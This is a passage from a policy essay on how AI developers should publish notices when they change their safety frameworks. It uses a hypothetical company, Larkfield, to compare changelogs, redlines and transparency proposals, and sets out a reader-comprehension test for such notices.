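Larkfield quotes both clauses in full because a shortened pair can mislead. Meta's changelog for version 2 of its framework has one of the clearest short entries, in which the measure for high-risk models changes from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Meta may now release models it used to hold back. But someone who read only that entry would think the change was larger than it was, because Meta also wrote in the policy that it won't deploy such a model without strong additional evidence that its safeguards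 bring the risk down to moderate or lower.

Larkfield should compile its list of changes from the redline, not from memory. OpenAI said in its 2023 framework that it would continue to give outside researchers and governments access to its models. Version 2 left outside evaluation to OpenAI's discretion, and Zhu found that none of the twelve changelog items mentions this change. Someone checking a redline line by line would have found the deleted sentence.

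A redline is a poor substitute for the rest of the notice. The redline Zhu traced marks fifteen passages, six of them only editorial, and readers have to work out which of the other nine matter. They also need the old text to check the developer's account. Anthropic's changelog for its Frontier Compliance Framework describes four versions, but the three earlier texts were no longer on the company's portal when Zhu looked, so readers could not check the changelog against them.

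The reason for a change is more useful if readers can tell whether the old rule proved unnecessary or the developer couldn't meet it. Anthropic recognises this difference when it says it will strive not to lower the goals in its Roadmap simply because it is unable to achieve them. Larkfield addresses this by stating that it met the old rule for every release.

The case for naming who approved the change is weaker, though the name at least lets readers of Larkfield's notice know whom to ask about the 1% limit. The Future of Life Institute (2025) quotes the EU code's requirement that signatories "clearly define, assign and document" responsibility for these risks at every level. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks don't make clear who makes the final decision on steps such as pausing development, or who can veto them.

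Nothing in the research or the law shows that a notice should list planned models or include an objection. Larkfield lists the models because a customer deciding whether to buy Heron Legal cares more about that model than about the general rule. The objection lets readers test the stated reason for the change, but a developer could choose an objection that is easy to answer. A better one would come from someone inside the company who argued against the change, or from an outside reviewer.

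### Published proposals

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would give readers part of this information. They differ mainly in whether the developer reports changes to the text of its safety policy or what it did with each model.

| Proposal | What the developer would publish | What readers would learn about Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu's enumeration duty | Every material change to a commitment, with its direction | Larkfield weakened its rule on testing, but they wouldn't learn how many models this affects. |
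| Stelling and colleagues' call for changelogs | A changelog with justifications | What changed and why |
| Anthropic's proposal for a transparency law | A system card for each new model or substantial new capability, and a statement of compliance with the framework | Which tests Larkfield ran on a model, if the model needs a card |
| GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* | Test results for each behaviour the developer has specified, or the reason for not testing it, and any significant violations | Larkfield did not test Heron Legal, and why, if the same rule covered dangerous capabilities. |

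Reporting only the policy's text or only the company's practice would leave a gap. Readers of Zhu's list would learn in January that Larkfield is allowed to skip tests, but not whether it later did. Readers of a system card that followed GovAI's suggestion would learn in spring that Larkfield had not tested Heron Legal. They might not learn that this broke no promise, or that it would have broken one a few months earlier. Larkfield's full notice and its later release note together cover the text and the practice.

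Anthropic's proposal also leaves room for argument about which models need a card. Larkfield could say that Heron Legal is an existing model with no substantial new capability. Outsiders would find this hard to dispute without a test.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for a whole framework, including a changelog section. METR published the November version as a comparison with the August one, with a key that shows which passages are based on the EU code, California's law or neither. A developer could use a similar key to show which of its edits the law required. METR warns that the template doesn't represent its own recommendations.

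The template also contains a compromise that Larkfield could have considered. The developer runs lighter, possibly automated tests after each stage of later training, and a full assessment whenever a model's capabilities materially change. With a rule like this, Larkfield might have caught the chemistry tutor without testing every model for two weeks. The rule would also fit European law better. METR quotes EU guidelines under which a developer's later work on a model is part of the same model's life, and the developer must assess the most serious risks continuously throughout it. If the Heron models are powerful enough to fall under these duties, Larkfield may find it hard to justify exempting 31 models on computing power alone.

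### A test with readers

Larkfield can't tell whether its notice is clear by asking the people who wrote it, because they already know what changed. It could instead give the notice to ten people who didn't work on the policy, such as customers, journalists and staff from other departments, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary. They would have a few minutes to read it and could look back at it while answering these questions:

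- Larkfield fine-tunes a model in April using 0.5% of the original computing power. Must it test the model before release? (No.)
- Larkfield trains a new model from scratch. Must it test that one? (Yes.)
- Would your answer to either question have been different last year? (Yes, to the first.)
- Larkfield releases a small fine-tuned model on 20 February. Must it test that one? (Yes.)
- How many of last year's 40 fine-tuned models could Larkfield have released untested? (31.)

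The second question is meant to identify readers who wrongly think Larkfield has stopped testing altogether. Each question is about the effect of the change, so nobody can answer it by repeating a phrase from the notice, such as "weakens our testing commitment".

A reasonable pass mark is for at least nine of the ten people to get the first three questions right. If p is the share of all such readers who would do so, the chance that the notice passes is

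10 × p<sup>9</sup> × (1 − p) + p<sup>10</sup>.

A notice that 60% of readers understand would pass about 5% of the time, and one that 95% understand would pass 91% of the time. With only ten people, the test is worse at rejecting middling notices, since one that 80% understand would pass 38% of the time. The number of people and the pass mark are matters of judgement. A developer with millions of users could afford a larger test.

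If the notice fails, Larkfield should ask people which words led them to the wrong answer, rewrite those words and test the new draft on ten different people. A developer should also say how many rounds it needed, because repeated attempts make it easier to pass by luck. If the rewriting didn't help, a notice that 60% of readers understand would have a 13% chance of passing at least once in three rounds.

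Whoever writes the questions should work from the redline, not the draft notice. Otherwise, if the notice's author forgot a change, no question will cover it, and every reader could get full marks without knowing about it.

Before recruiting anyone, Larkfield could also ask a language model to apply Zhu's published codebook to the draft. This should help find omissions, since the models that checked Zhu's coding agreed with him 94% of the time on whether a notice mentioned a change at all. They were less reliable on vague lines, so Larkfield would still need people to find out whether a sentence is clear.

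### Objections

Fuller notices may expose **security details**. Larkfield's notice adds little risk, since the 1% limit is already in its public framework, but a change to how a developer protects its models from theft could be more sensitive. Anthropic's rules for its Risk Reports are a useful precedent. Anthropic may remove material to comply with the law or to protect intellectual property, public safety or privacy, but it must disclose that it has done so. Under these rules, redactions go too far if a reader of the public version could no longer meaningfully assess its conclusions. A notice that leaves out the direction of a change would fail this test.

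Lawyers may worry about liability, especially since, as Stelling and colleagues note, it is legally unclear what counts as violating a framework in California. If an untested Heron model caused an accident, a claimant might well quote "This change weakens our testing commitment" in court. But the claimant could show the same thing by comparing the two versions, and it would be harder to accuse Larkfield of misleading customers if it had told them plainly that it no longer tests every model. The factual claims are riskier, such as the figure of 31 and the statement that Larkfield has always met the old rule, so its lawyers should check them against company records. If Larkfield has not met the old rule, it should say so in the notice, even though this could be costly.

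One fair objection is that notices like this would be too long for a large revision. Larkfield's notice has fewer than 400 words, but it covers only one change. Anthropic made 86 material changes in version 3.0 of its policy, so notices of that length would have totaled more than 30,000 words, about twice as long as the account it published. A developer in this position could write full notices for the few most serious changes and list the others in a table, with the old rule, the new rule and the direction of each change. At 40 words a row, even 86 changes would take only about 3,400 words. The developer would have to decide which changes are the most serious, but readers could check its choice because every change would be described.

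The notice also makes **hostile headlines** easier to write. A journalist could turn "31 of 40" into "AI company drops safety tests for most of its fine-tuned models". This would be accurate unless Larkfield tests some of them voluntarily, and a developer that can't defend an accurate headline should reconsider the change. Vague notices don't reliably prevent such coverage, because watchdog groups look for weakened policies themselves. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), for example, is based on a report by the Future of Life Institute. Candour can still put Larkfield at a disadvantage to quieter competitors, so it has a commercial interest in a rule requiring all developers to publish clear notices.

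The most serious objection is that fuller notices could discourage useful revisions. Some safety rules turn out to be wasteful. Larkfield spent a total of about 62 weeks testing the 31 smaller models, and 30 of them needed no new safeguards. A nervous company might keep such a rule just to avoid publishing the word "weakens", and so use up time that it could spend on more dangerous models. The figures in the notice partly answer this objection, because they are also Larkfield's best argument for the change.

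A company could also avoid these notices by writing vaguer rules, such as a promise to test fine-tuned models "as appropriate", and no rule about change notices can prevent this. Scores like those from Stelling and colleagues give developers some reason to keep their promises specific. Regulators could go further and require developers to state in their frameworks which models they will test and when.
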